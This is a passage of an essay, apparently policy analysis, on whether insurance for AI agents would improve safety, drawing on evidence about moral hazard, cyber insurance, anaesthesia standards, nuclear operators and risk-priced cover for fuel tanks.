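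All the drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study had insurance, so we can't tell from the results whether monitored customers drive more safely than they would without insurance. The results do suggest that an insurer can substantially reduce moral hazard by monitoring how careful its customers are and rewarding them for care. But the 30% improvement lasted only while drivers were monitored. If people who approve payments behave the same way, monitoring them for one month before renewal would do little to make them more careful during the other eleven.

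Few customers agreed to be monitored, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked monitoring as much as losing $93. In their simulations, forcing the insurer to make its data public reduced monitoring and left consumers worse off, because the insurer had less to gain from collecting the data. This is a problem for proposals to legally require AI insurers to pool data they paid to collect.

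The car insurer also raised a customer's premium by 10% to 50% at renewal after a claim, which works like a delayed deductible. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has full cover, and a $1 million mistake would raise its premium by 50% for three years, costing it $100,000 in total. Approval makes the mistake three percentage points less likely, which saves the firm $3,000 a year in expected surcharges. With the $16,667 discount, the firm saves $19,667, which is $333 less than the approver costs.

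Surcharges after an accident may give firms that use AI agents a weaker incentive to prevent accidents. Parra and Winter explain that avoiding an accident can lower a customer's future premiums because insurers then infer that the customer is less risky. If a firm has replaced its agent since an accident, insurers learn less from that accident about the firm's future risk.

### When a safeguard invites more risk

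Even an uninsured firm may take more risk because it has a safeguard. The best-known evidence for this effect, called risk compensation, also comes from cars. In the 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* reports that the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1975 that these rules had not reduced traffic deaths. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (2016), he explains that seat belts encourage more reckless driving by making crashes less dangerous for drivers. Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them.

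Some of the strongest evidence for risk compensation comes from Formula One racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. From 1963 to 1973, safety changes had no effect, on average, on the number of driver casualties.

Peltzman's result for ordinary drivers has held up less well. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) noted that several other researchers had found that seat belts and federal safety standards greatly reduced deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some risk compensation, but much larger direct benefits from the safety devices. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer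 data and found little or no compensation.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests have found some offsetting behaviour, but that these tests used aggregate data, which makes it hard to tell whether the people with safer cars were the ones driving worse. Drivers probably compensate for some safety improvements, but seldom enough to cancel the whole benefit.

Firms that use AI agents may compensate more than ordinary drivers do because, like racing drivers, they have more to gain from taking risks. A commuter who drives faster gains only a few minutes, but a firm can save staff time with every task it hands to an agent, so it has a strong incentive to use a new safeguard as a reason to hand over more.

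Suppose the bookkeeping firm adds approval, which reduces its expected harm from $40,000 to $10,000 a year. It then gives the agent access to clients' savings accounts. If a mistake could cost $4 million instead of $1 million, expected harm returns to $40,000. If it could cost $2 million, expected harm is $20,000, half of what it was before approval. The firm may find the wider permissions worth this risk because the agent does more work. But an insurer that measures only the effect of approval on the original tasks will overestimate how much safer the firm has become.

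A policy limit can discourage an insured firm from taking some extra risks. With a $1 million limit, the firm would have to pay $3 million of a $4 million loss itself. It would have less reason to avoid those risks if its insurer raised the limit.

### Moral hazard among sellers and users of agents

In their paper on pricing agents from the agents' records, Xu and colleagues argue that insurance can make both sellers and customers less careful. If a policy covers everything that customers lose, the company selling the agent has less reason to invest in safety. Insured customers may also use the agent for higher-stakes work. This is moral hazard if they do it because they are insured, and risk compensation if they do it because they trust a safeguard.

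Xu and colleagues conclude that the seller must remain liable for part of the loss, but they don't say how much. For a rough estimate, suppose the developer in the earlier example of 1,000 smaller bookkeeping firms could spend $1 million a year on a redesign that would prevent $5 million of expected harm. If its customers wouldn't pay extra for the safer version, the developer would have to bear at least a fifth of their losses for the redesign to be worthwhile. Its contracts cap its liability at $12,000, so it would bear at most 2.4% of a $500,000 loss.

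For users, the paper recommends deductibles, coinsurance and a warranty about how they deploy the agent. A user would tell the insurer what kind of task the agent does, how independently it acts, how much money it can move and whether it works on live systems. Using the agent for medical, financial or legal decisions without the insurer's agreement could change or void the cover. A similar term would also address risk compensation, because it could require the bookkeeping firm to get the insurer's agreement before giving the agent access to clients' savings accounts.

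The paper estimates that 20% coinsurance would cut the insurer's claims costs by 20%, and that a $2,000 deductible with a $500,000 cap would cut them by 53%. These figures don't mean that agents would cause less harm. With 20% coinsurance, for example, the insurer pays less because the user pays 20% of each loss. The paper gives good reasons to expect moral hazard among sellers and users, but it doesn't measure how either group changes its behaviour.

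### Firms with less care to lose

Supporters of insurance can reply that moral hazard does little damage when a firm wasn't being careful in the first place. Suppose another bookkeeping firm faces the same 4% risk but believes that the risk is only 1% and that approval would cut it to 0.25%. It expects approval to save $7,500 a year, so it won't spend $20,000 on an approver, with or without full cover.

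A large enough discount could make the firm safer. A 35% discount is worth $23,333, so the firm would adopt approval whatever it believed about its own risk, and its expected harm would fall from $40,000 to $10,000. Ben-Shahar and Logue similarly argue, in the Cato Institute version of their article, that insurance turns a vague threat of liability into specific precautions and supplies knowledge firms often lack.

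The $300,000 deductible works less well for this firm. The firm would save $11,667 on its premium through the 25% discount, but it would expect to save only $2,250 on its share of losses. The total, $13,917, is less than approval would cost. A deductible gives the right incentive only if the firm understands its risk, while a discount can work even if only the insurer does. Insurers should therefore rely more on discounts or coverage conditions when their customers are overconfident.

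Some firms understand the risk but don't expect to bear it, because they have few assets or expect the government to rescue them. These firms also take little care already, so insurance can't reduce it much. But insurance will make them safer only if the insurer offers strong enough terms and checks that they comply.

Overconfident firms may also think the policy is overpriced and decline to buy it. Trout notes that overconfident people tend to go without insurance, though it is unclear whether firms do the same. If they do, the firms that insurance could help most might buy it only when customers or the law require it.

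Insurance may also lead more firms to use agents, since a cautious business might wait until it can insure the losses. Trout separates care from activity, meaning how much of something a firm does. Insurance could improve care at every firm that already uses an agent and still increase total harm if many more firms start using one. Looking only at each firm's precautions can miss this increase. The new users would also gain from the agent's work, so the extra harm alone wouldn't make their decision a bad one.

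Suppose an insurer covers 100 well-informed bookkeeping firms and 100 overconfident ones, all with the same agent and enough money to pay for their mistakes. Without insurance, only the well-informed firms use approval, and expected harm is $5 million a year. With full cover and a 25% discount, no firm uses it and expected harm rises to $8 million. With a 35% discount, every firm uses it and expected harm falls to $2 million. But if the overconfident firms refuse to buy that policy, expected harm stays at $5 million.

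## What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents. Many of the same insurers sell it to the same businesses, and they have had more than two decades to use it to improve computer security.

### The hope in 2012

In October 2012, the US government brought together about 60 insurers, risk managers, security experts, academics and officials to find out why the cyber insurance market was still small. The Department of Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012) records why officials wanted it to grow. A Commerce Department task force had called cyber insurance a potentially "effective, market-driven way of increasing cybersecurity". Insurers would charge well-protected companies less, and would learn which protections worked in the process. Schwarcz and Wolff add in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that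 people expected insurers to keep up with new threats better than regulators could, because insurers update their policies every year.

Insurers of AI agents now face several of the obstacles the workshop participants described. Cyber insurers had plenty of data on breaches of personal information but little on other incidents, and the industry had no agreed security standards for comparing companies. Insurers also feared a "cyber hurricane", a single event that would hit many customers before the insurers had built up enough reserves. Tyler Moore, a computer scientist who spoke at the workshop, was more concerned that so many companies depended on the same few computer platforms than about moral hazard, which he did not consider a main barrier.

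Participants asked for a secure way to share anonymous incident data. The department had held four such meetings by 2014, but CISA's *Cybersecurity Insurance* shows that in December 2020 the government was still discussing a shared database with insurers. Major insurers set up their own data-sharing partnership in 2021.

### Ransomware and the price of cover

Cyber insurance was very profitable at first. Trout reports that US cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% in 2017, meaning they paid 32.4 cents in claims for each dollar of premium. Insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%. That same year, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world and caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion, respectively. Trout concludes that insurers had priced in such attacks.

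This conclusion seems too generous. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, puts total US cyber premiums at about $2 billion a year around that time. At a loss ratio of 32.4%, claims would have been about $650 million, so insurers in other countries or other kinds of policy must have covered most of the $3 billion. The drug company Merck, for example, had a long dispute with its property insurers over a $1.4 billion NotPetya loss.

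Ransomware was much worse for cyber insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff write that a spike in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry. Trout mainly blames the COVID-19 pandemic, when employees began working from home on poorly secured connections. He attributes the losses to a failure to foresee a pandemic, not a failure to price cyber risk. But by Schwarcz and Wolff's dates, the spike began before the pandemic, and insurers could have asked customers to secure remote connections in advance. Trout and colleagues later argued that if the industry had pressed for minimum security requirements earlier, it might have spread multi-factor authentication sooner and reduced the surge.

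Insurers responded with higher prices and stricter requirements. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023), US premiums more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, to $4.6 billion, excluding surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual or difficult risks. Loss ratios then returned to about their earlier levels. The new requirements may have helped, but higher prices alone can lower a loss ratio. If an insurer with a 70% loss ratio doubles its premiums and pays the same claims, the ratio drops to 35% even if the insurer has prevented no attacks.

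Customers again have more bargaining power than insurers. US prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row in early 2026, according to figures from the ratings agency AM Best reported in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). The loss ratio rose to 53% in 2025, exceeding 50% for the first time since the ransomware surge. Total premiums rose from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion, but *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* (2026) attributes most of the increase to insurers moving existing business to the US from abroad. AM Best's Christopher Graham told Reinsurance News that insurers raised prices immediately after the ransomware surge, but that now prices are falling faster while losses rise.

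Insurers can still make money at a loss ratio of 53%, but falling prices weaken their influence over security because customers can more easily find an insurer that requires less. Trout and colleagues argue that competition while prices are falling also makes the next price increase larger, because losses grow when insurers stop insisting on good security. AI insurers could go through the same cycle. They might require approval steps after a bad year and drop the requirement a few years later, even if the agents still make the same mistakes.

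### How insurers price cyber risk

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers helped companies pay for attacks and avoid liability, but did little to make their systems more secure. They say the problem began with scarce data. Companies kept quiet about most incidents that the law didn't require them to report, and attackers changed tactics as companies improved their defences. Insurers therefore struggled to learn from past claims which controls mattered.

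Checking a company's security was also difficult, because finding the weaknesses in a large network takes extensive testing and expertise. Insurers relied on questionnaires instead, which can't show whether a company has set up its controls properly. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers came to set premiums by revenue and sector, so companies could expect no discount for better security. Insurers also limited how much cover they sold, because they feared that one attack would hit many customers at once.

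In 2022, ten years after the workshop, the US passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff see this as the government finally collecting the data it had hoped insurers would collect, and they want the government to start sooner with AI.

Research on pricing suggests that Schwarcz and Wolff's account fits many insurers but not all of them. Romanosky and colleagues examined the formulas that US insurers used to set cyber premiums. Their summary, which the security expert Schneier (2017) quotes in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, describes "a surprising variation" in how sophisticated the formulas were. Many policies had a simple flat rate based on expected loss. Others took account of a company's revenue or assets and its industry, and the more sophisticated ones also used its answers about security. The discounts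 of up to 25% that Panda and colleagues found in insurers' filings are another exception to Schwarcz and Wolff's account.

A pricing formula shows only what an insurer may charge, but a 2025 study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen used data on actual policies from one of the largest US insurance brokers. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) includes Ning's summary of the results. Outside companies had scored each firm's security by scanning for signs of problems such as software flaws and malware infections. These scores help predict attacks, but they didn't meaningfully affect premiums. Insurers mainly managed their risk by limiting how much cover they sold, particularly to large firms.

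The firms' own descriptions of their security helped predict which firms obtained insurance, while the outside scores did not. This suggests that insurers used security information more to choose customers than to set prices, and that they relied on the less dependable information. The analysis of who obtained cover used data from 2021 and 2022, when insurers were unusually strict, so insurers may have paid less attention to security in other years. Ning also warns that smaller insurers may not have had access to the outside scores.

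Some insurers help in ways that don't depend on prices. In the same report, Sezaneh Seymour and Daniel Woods of the cyber insurer Coalition agree that attackers move too fast for insurers to wait for years of claims data. Coalition runs decoy systems to learn which weaknesses criminals are exploiting, then warns customers who have those weaknesses. These warnings are useful because ransomware often gets in by a few common routes. In 2024, 45% of ransomware claims began with a virtual private network, which employees use to connect from outside the office, and another 18% with remote desktop software.

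A warning works only if someone at the company reads and acts on it. In a survey by the insurer QBE, nearly a third of respondents didn't know of any free risk management services in their cyber policy.

### Signs that insured companies became safer

Pain and Romanosky cite an estimate that the median annual loss from cyber incidents rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million over 15 years. Losses might have grown even faster without insurance, so this rise doesn't show that insurance failed. Insurance also covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses, according to Trout and colleagues, so even a large improvement among insured companies might barely change the total. Better evidence would have to come from the insured companies.

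Supporters' favourite example is multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making it standard across the industry. Pain and Romanosky describe an airport that Allianz refused to insure, partly because people could log in remotely without multi-factor authentication. They also cite a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, in which 76% of companies said they had invested more in security to apply for cyber insurance. In a survey by Delinea, another security company, 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them.

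Sophos and Delinea sell security products, so they benefit if companies think insurers require them. The surveys also don't show what the companies would have done without insurance. Regulators and software companies were promoting multi-factor authentication in the same years, and companies that take security seriously may be more likely both to install it and to buy insurance. Still, a refusal like the airport's gives a company a strong reason to act quickly, and insurers probably did speed up adoption. Adoption was still incomplete in 2024. Pain and Romanosky cite the Identity Theft Resource Center's finding that multi-factor authentication could have prevented four of the six breaches that year that each affected at least 100 million people.

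Claims data can also show which controls go with fewer losses. A study by the insurance broker Marsh, which Pain and Romanosky cite, found that organisations that regularly test their plans for responding to an attack are significantly less likely to make a breach-related claim. But these organisations probably do many other things well, such as installing updates promptly, and those practices may explain the difference.

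An insurer can use such a result to set prices without knowing the cause, because it only needs to predict who will make a claim. But the cause matters if the aim is safety. Once insurers offer a discount for rehearsals, badly run companies will start holding them too, and those companies may not become more secure. The discount would then become less accurate, because insurers could no longer use rehearsals to identify well-run companies.

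Trends in claims can differ between insurers. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that the severity of its cyber claims fell by more than 50% in the first half of 2025, and credits larger companies' investment in security. Insurance Journal reports that in Chubb's claims data, which run to December 2025, severity remained stable for small companies, rose considerably for medium-sized ones and rose even more for large ones. The two insurers measured different periods and have different customers, so neither trend is strong evidence about the security of insured companies in general.

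Loss ratios also vary between insurers, which might mean some are better at making customers secure. Trout looked at surplus lines insurers, which write the largest and most complex cyber policies. Between 2015 and 2017, only those around the 95th percentile had loss ratios above 100%. Even the worst-hit insurers' loss ratios rarely exceeded about 130%, and these insurers typically recovered within a year or two.

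Luck could explain much of this. Suppose many equally skilled insurers each have 200 customers, every customer has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, and each insurer collects $4 million in premiums. Their expected loss ratio is 50%, but in any given year about 13% would pay no claims and about 14% would have a loss ratio of at least 100%. An insurer with low loss ratios for many years is less likely to be just lucky, though it may have picked safer customers or charged higher premiums.

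Allianz Commercial cites insurance industry figures showing that insured companies' cyber losses in Germany rose by about 70% over four years, while the economic impact of cybercrime there rose by 250%. If insured losses had grown as fast as the wider damage, they would be about twice as large. Allianz attributes the gap to policyholders' greater awareness, the conditions they must meet to get insurance, and insurers' advice and help after attacks.

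However, the two figures may measure different things. Allianz doesn't explain how the damage to the economy was estimated, but Germany's best-known estimates come from surveys by the digital industry association Bitkom. The Next Web's *87% of German companies were attacked last year* reports that companies often can't measure these losses precisely, and that the totals include indirect costs such as damage to reputation. If insurers' figures include only what their policies cover, they will leave out many of these costs.

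Insured companies also differ from uninsured ones in ways that affect their losses. According to heise online's *Protection against attacks*, about 58% of German chemical and pharmaceutical companies have cyber insurance, compared with about a quarter of media service providers. A drug company may spend more on security because a shutdown would be expensive, and it would have that reason even without insurance.

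Insurers can widen the gap further just by turning away companies with weak security. Suppose half of 100 companies are insured. Each half contains 25 careful companies that lose an average of €10,000 a year and 25 careless ones that lose an average of €50,000, so the average loss is €30,000 in both halves. Insurers then refuse to renew cover for 15 of the careless companies. The average loss falls to about €21,400 among insured companies and rises to about €34,600 among uninsured ones, even though no company's security has changed.

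### Separating cause from selection

Ning's study comes closest to showing how insurance affects a company's security. In the broker's data, companies that had suffered incidents or had worse outside security scores were more likely to buy insurance. If riskier companies are more likely to buy it, a simple comparison of insured and uninsured companies will make insurance look less helpful than it is, though selection can also bias the comparison in insurance's favour.

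The study also tested for moral hazard and found no evidence that buying insurance made companies riskier, measured by either their scores or their chance of an incident. Pain and Romanosky don't report that the companies became safer either. A comparison that starts when a company buys insurance could miss some of the benefit, because the company may have improved its security beforehand to qualify.

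One reason for the lack of moral hazard may be that insured companies still bear much of the cost of an attack. Pain and Romanosky estimate that insurance pays close to 70% of the cost of an incident for small and medium-sized businesses. Trout and colleagues cite a much lower figure, 28% of losses in the average breach. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but under either one a careless company would pay a substantial part of the loss itself.

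*Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour* also found no sign of moral hazard in an online experiment with 4,800 people in four countries. Participants who bought insurance maintained or improved their security practices. But company managers may respond differently from individuals in an experiment. The participants also chose whether to buy insurance, so the buyers may already have been more cautious.

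Researchers could get clearer evidence if insurers introduced multi-factor authentication requirements at different times. They could compare attacks on companies whose insurer had just begun requiring it with attacks on similar companies whose insurer had not. Cohen and Dehejia used the dates of car insurance laws in a similar way. To include companies that lost their cover for refusing to comply, researchers would also need incident data on uninsured companies, which insurers don't have.

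### Ransom payments

Insurance could make crime more profitable even if it makes policyholders more secure. Suppose a ransomware attack will cost a company $2 million in lost business unless it pays, and the company can raise only $300,000. Without insurance, $300,000 is the most the criminals can get. If its insurance covers ransoms up to $1 million, the criminals can demand more than three times as much. An insurer that would otherwise have to cover the lost business may prefer to pay the $1 million. But the payment encourages the criminals to attack others, and the insurer loses little from those attacks unless the victims are also its customers.

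Insurance can also help a victim avoid paying a ransom. Pain and Romanosky describe a public sector organisation whose insurer put it in touch with investigators and lawyers after a ransomware attack. The organisation recovered its data without paying, and the insurer contributed to the cost. They also report that crisis costs, such as lawyers, investigators and public relations, make up about 52% of cyber claim expenses on average, so ransoms must account for less than half.

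Few public figures compare the ransoms paid by insured and uninsured victims. A simple comparison would be misleading if insured victims tended to be larger companies, because criminals can demand more from a large company whether or not it has insurance. A fair comparison would also have to account for whether the victims had working backups and whether the criminals had stolen their data. There is good reason to suspect that insurance raises the amount criminals can get, but these examples can't show by how much or how often.

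Insurers' security requirements may also do less to prevent ransom payments than they once did. A company with good backups can restore its files without paying, but it can't stop criminals from publishing data they have stolen. Allianz Commercial says data theft makes a ransom payment more likely. Data theft occurred in 40% of its large cyber claims in the first half of 2025, up from 25% in 2024.

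### What is different about agents

Schwarcz and Wolff consider cyber incidents almost always deliberate but accept that AI harms can result from accidents. Some agent losses should therefore be easier to predict and prevent than cyberattacks, because criminals look for ways around new defences. An agent that confuses suppliers with similar names doesn't try to get around the bookkeeping firm's approval step, so evidence that the step works may stay useful for longer.

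Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that this will help much outside narrow, established uses of AI, because the technology changes so quickly. Paying invoices may become such a use, but the work of a general-purpose agent that does a new job every week probably won't. AI differs less from cyber than they suggest. Incidents such as outages and wrongful handling of data made up a record 28% of the value of Allianz's large cyber claims in 2024, and agents also face deliberate attacks, such as instructions a fraudster hides in an invoice.

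Another advantage is that insurers can test an agent on the work it will do. Cyber insurers sometimes require a test in which specialists try to break into an applicant's network. Such a test can find a way in but can't show how likely criminals are to use it. By contrast, running the bookkeeping agent on sample invoices directly measures how often it chooses the wrong supplier. Insurers still have to act on the results, and Ning's study suggests that cyber insurers made little use of outside security scores when setting prices.

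Data on agents may also be easier to collect. Cyber insurers have had to learn about customers' systems largely one customer at a time. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of AI deployments, so agreements with those three companies could give insurers usage data on most of the market. Cyber insurers already have similar partnerships with cloud vendors, which Woods and Wolff (2024) list among the products for transferring cyber risk. Trout and colleagues say these partnerships have made it profitable to sell smaller policies.

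They also expect companies to be more willing to share data on agents' mistakes than on cyberattacks. A report that an agent invents facts in 2% of its answers reveals no personal information and gives attackers little help. But claims data could be harder to combine than in cyber insurance, where most cover is now in standalone policies. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that AI losses fall under many kinds of insurance, so insurers will have fewer chances to build expertise in one place. For example, a professional liability insurer might see the bookkeeping agent's mistaken payments, while a cyber insurer sees the cases in which someone tricked it.

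## Insurance lines where safety improved

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent, but supporters can point to other fields where insurers were involved and accidents became rarer. Trout and colleagues cite anaesthesia, electrical products and cars, and Trout also draws on nuclear power elsewhere. Regulators, engineers and professional bodies were also working on the same problems, so these fields might have become safer without insurers.

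### Anaesthesia

In the early 1980s, anaesthesiologists made up 3% of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). Eichhorn chaired the Harvard committee that responded with safety standards in 1985. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) traces the committee's work to questions from Harvard's own malpractice insurer about whether major accidents were preventable.

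The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards in 1986. A qualified person had to stay in the room throughout, and an alarm had to sound if a ventilator became disconnected. In 1989 the society also required pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood.

Insurers then lowered premiums for doctors who complied. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) lists discounts in several states, mostly between 15% and 25%. A 20% discount in Massachusetts was worth about $3,400 a year in 1990. Louisiana's insurer made pulse oximeters compulsory.

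The Massachusetts insurer had averaged six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen before its discount programme began in July 1987. It received none between January 1988 and March 1989, and two in the next eleven months. These figures are encouraging, but a programme that started in mid-1987 can't easily explain such a sudden drop in early 1988, because malpractice claims often arrive a year or more after the injury.

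Supporters also credit the standards with a large fall in deaths, but the standards came too late to have caused it. Islam and Auerbach's *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* cites estimates of about 5,000 deaths a year from general anaesthesia in the United States in the 1970s and about half as many in the 1980s. The lower estimate was already in print in 1985, a year before the national standards.

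Harvard's own records are more direct evidence. In more than a million operations from 1976 to 1988, Eichhorn found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia, and judged that better monitoring could have prevented eight. Only one accident happened after Harvard adopted its standards, though Islam and Auerbach note that the difference was not statistically significant.

In a randomised trial of 20,802 patients, doctors using pulse oximeters detected more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients had no fewer deaths or complications. The trial was probably too small to show whether oximeters make patients safer. At Harvard's rate of eight preventable accidents per million operations, a trial of this size would have only about a 15% chance of including one.

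Eichhorn considers the fall in premiums better evidence. Harvard's anaesthesiologists paid 66% less in 1991 than in 1986, and he argues that insurers wouldn't have cut prices so much unless accidents had become rarer and less severe. But lower premiums don't show why there were fewer accidents, and Islam and Auerbach report that other researchers gave as much credit to better training and safer drugs. Some of the savings also had nothing to do with anaesthesia, since Massachusetts expected to cut its base rate for all doctors by 20% to 25% in 1991.

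The discounts may not have been essential. Turpin reports that Colorado's insurer published safety guidelines without requiring doctors to follow them or offering a discount, and claims against anaesthesiologists still fell. Eichhorn says many anaesthesiologists, if not most, already followed their own versions of the national standards. The others had a strong reason to comply even without a discount, because a doctor who injured a patient while wilfully ignoring the standards was certain to lose in court.

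Insurers seem to have contributed more by identifying the problem. Harvard's insurer could see how much anaesthesia accidents cost and asked whether doctors could prevent them. In *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership*, Cooper gives much of the credit for what followed to the leaders of Harvard's anaesthesia departments. They had the expertise to write the standards and the authority to persuade colleagues to follow them.

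The profession also learned from malpractice claims across the country, which the society's Closed Claims Project studied to find the main causes of loss and suggest ways to prevent them (Posner 2001, *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution*). In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, a 1989 study of 1,175 of these claims, reviewers judged that pulse oximeters and carbon dioxide monitors together might have prevented 93% of the preventable accidents. The study came out three years after the first national standards, so it probably didn't prompt them, but it gave doctors a reason to buy the newer monitors.

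### Nuclear operators

The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 led the nuclear industry to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced operators to inspect one another's plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a panel President Carter set up had recommended such a body. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry oversees INPO but has given it the authority to press individual members to change.

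INPO appears to have made nuclear plants more reliable. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* describes a 1998 MIT modelling study, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Fewer shutdowns suggest operators were running their plants better, but the number of shutdowns doesn't directly measure the risk of a serious accident.

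It is harder to show that insurance gave INPO its influence. Supporters say that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' mutual insurer, uses INPO's ratings. *Free markets promoting nuclear safety*, a student article from Northwood University, says that premiums rise and fall with these ratings and that no insurer will cover a plant with the worst rating. Devanney, a blogger who praises INPO, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Neither source is strong evidence of how insurers set prices.

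Devanney also argues that operators wanted to inspect one another because the US nuclear liability scheme makes them share the cost of a major accident. Each operator could lose money through another's carelessness, so it had a reason to support an inspector with real authority. Insurance could plausibly improve safety this way without changing any plant's premium.

But operators also had their own reasons to improve. E&E News reports that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. The largest premium difference calculated earlier, about $395,000 a year, would take about 25 years to add up to that much. Operators also had to satisfy the government. In 1991 the congressional watchdog GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of doing its own inspections.

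### Electrical products and cars

Insurers have a stronger claim to have started the testing of electrical products, because they helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. Fire insurers had a direct interest in this testing because they paid when an insured building burned down, whether or not anyone was legally to blame.

It is hard to estimate how many fires this prevented, because manufacturers were also improving their designs and cities were writing building codes and expanding their fire services. Once governments wrote the laboratory's mark into law, a manufacturer might seek it to satisfy an inspector, an insurer or both. Insurers can reasonably take some credit for the resulting safety even where governments did the enforcing, because the law relied on a test that insurers had helped create.

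Car insurers also jointly fund testing through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so no insurer pays alone for research that also benefits its rivals. The institute's crash ratings work mainly by informing buyers. A carmaker with a poor rating may lose sales, which gives it a reason to redesign the car even if no driver's premium changes.

Much of the improvement in car safety came from elsewhere, however. The US government began requiring safety features in the 1960s, decades before the institute started rating cars in crash tests, and several of the studies described earlier found that these rules saved many lives. The government also runs its own crash tests. Comparing deaths in highly rated and poorly rated cars could show whether the ratings are accurate, but not whether carmakers would have built the safer cars without the ratings.

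### Leaking fuel tanks

The best evidence that insurers' prices can reduce accidents comes from petrol stations. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied underground fuel tank leaks, which can contaminate drinking water. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to prove they could pay for a clean-up. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund to cover these costs, financed mostly by petrol taxes. Owners typically paid about $100 per tank each year, regardless of how likely the tank was to leak.

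By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. This created something close to an experiment, because owners in neighbouring states with similar climates now paid very different prices for similar cover.

Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. In 2004, one insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early. Yin and colleagues estimated that bringing the work forward would cost about $2,700, so the owner had a financial reason to do it. In Illinois, replacing the tanks early would have cost the same but saved the owner nothing.

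The table shows the average share of sites that reported a leak or spill each year.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance, priced by risk | 6.51% | 2.56% | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23% | 2.82% | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62% | 1.84% | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks, but Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 percentage points more than Illinois's. With about 26,000 sites in Michigan, that is roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, this saved about $400 million.

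This estimate assumes that Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by as many percentage points as Illinois's. Michigan started with more leaks, so it may have had more room to improve. If its rate would instead have fallen by 46%, as Illinois's did, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks. It would still have cut Michigan's leak rate by more than a quarter.

Yin and colleagues found that about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout the period. These stations reduced their number of tanks by 16%, while similar stations in Illinois barely changed theirs. The other half came from stations that closed. The share of stations that closed was no larger in Michigan than in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak.

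Owners with private insurance might have hidden more leaks, since reporting one could raise their premium by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result. Failing to report a suspected leak carried a fine of $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. Buyers of petrol stations also usually tested the soil.

The age of Michigan's tanks complicates the comparison more seriously. Before 1995, its long-running stations had nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old as those in Illinois. Federal rules required owners to protect old tanks against corrosion by December 1998, which could have prevented more leaks in Michigan regardless of insurance. The gap between the two states narrowed in 1996, well before the deadline, but some owners may have upgraded early. Only one state in the study changed its system, and Yin and colleagues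 called for similar studies of nine other states that later closed their funds.

The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it can't show whether insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones would have been. But it is good evidence that risk-based prices reduce harm compared with a flat fee. This matters for AI agents because silent cover works like the flat fee.

Michigan later went back to a state fund. The Michigan Underground Storage Tank Authority's *Correction for the Michigan Underground Storage Tank Cleanup Fund now accepting claims* (2016) reports that the new fund began taking claims in January 2016. The deductible was $50,000, and small owners could pay to reduce it to $15,000. A deductible that large gives owners a reason to prevent leaks even if the fund doesn't charge more for old tanks.

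### Which conditions agents meet

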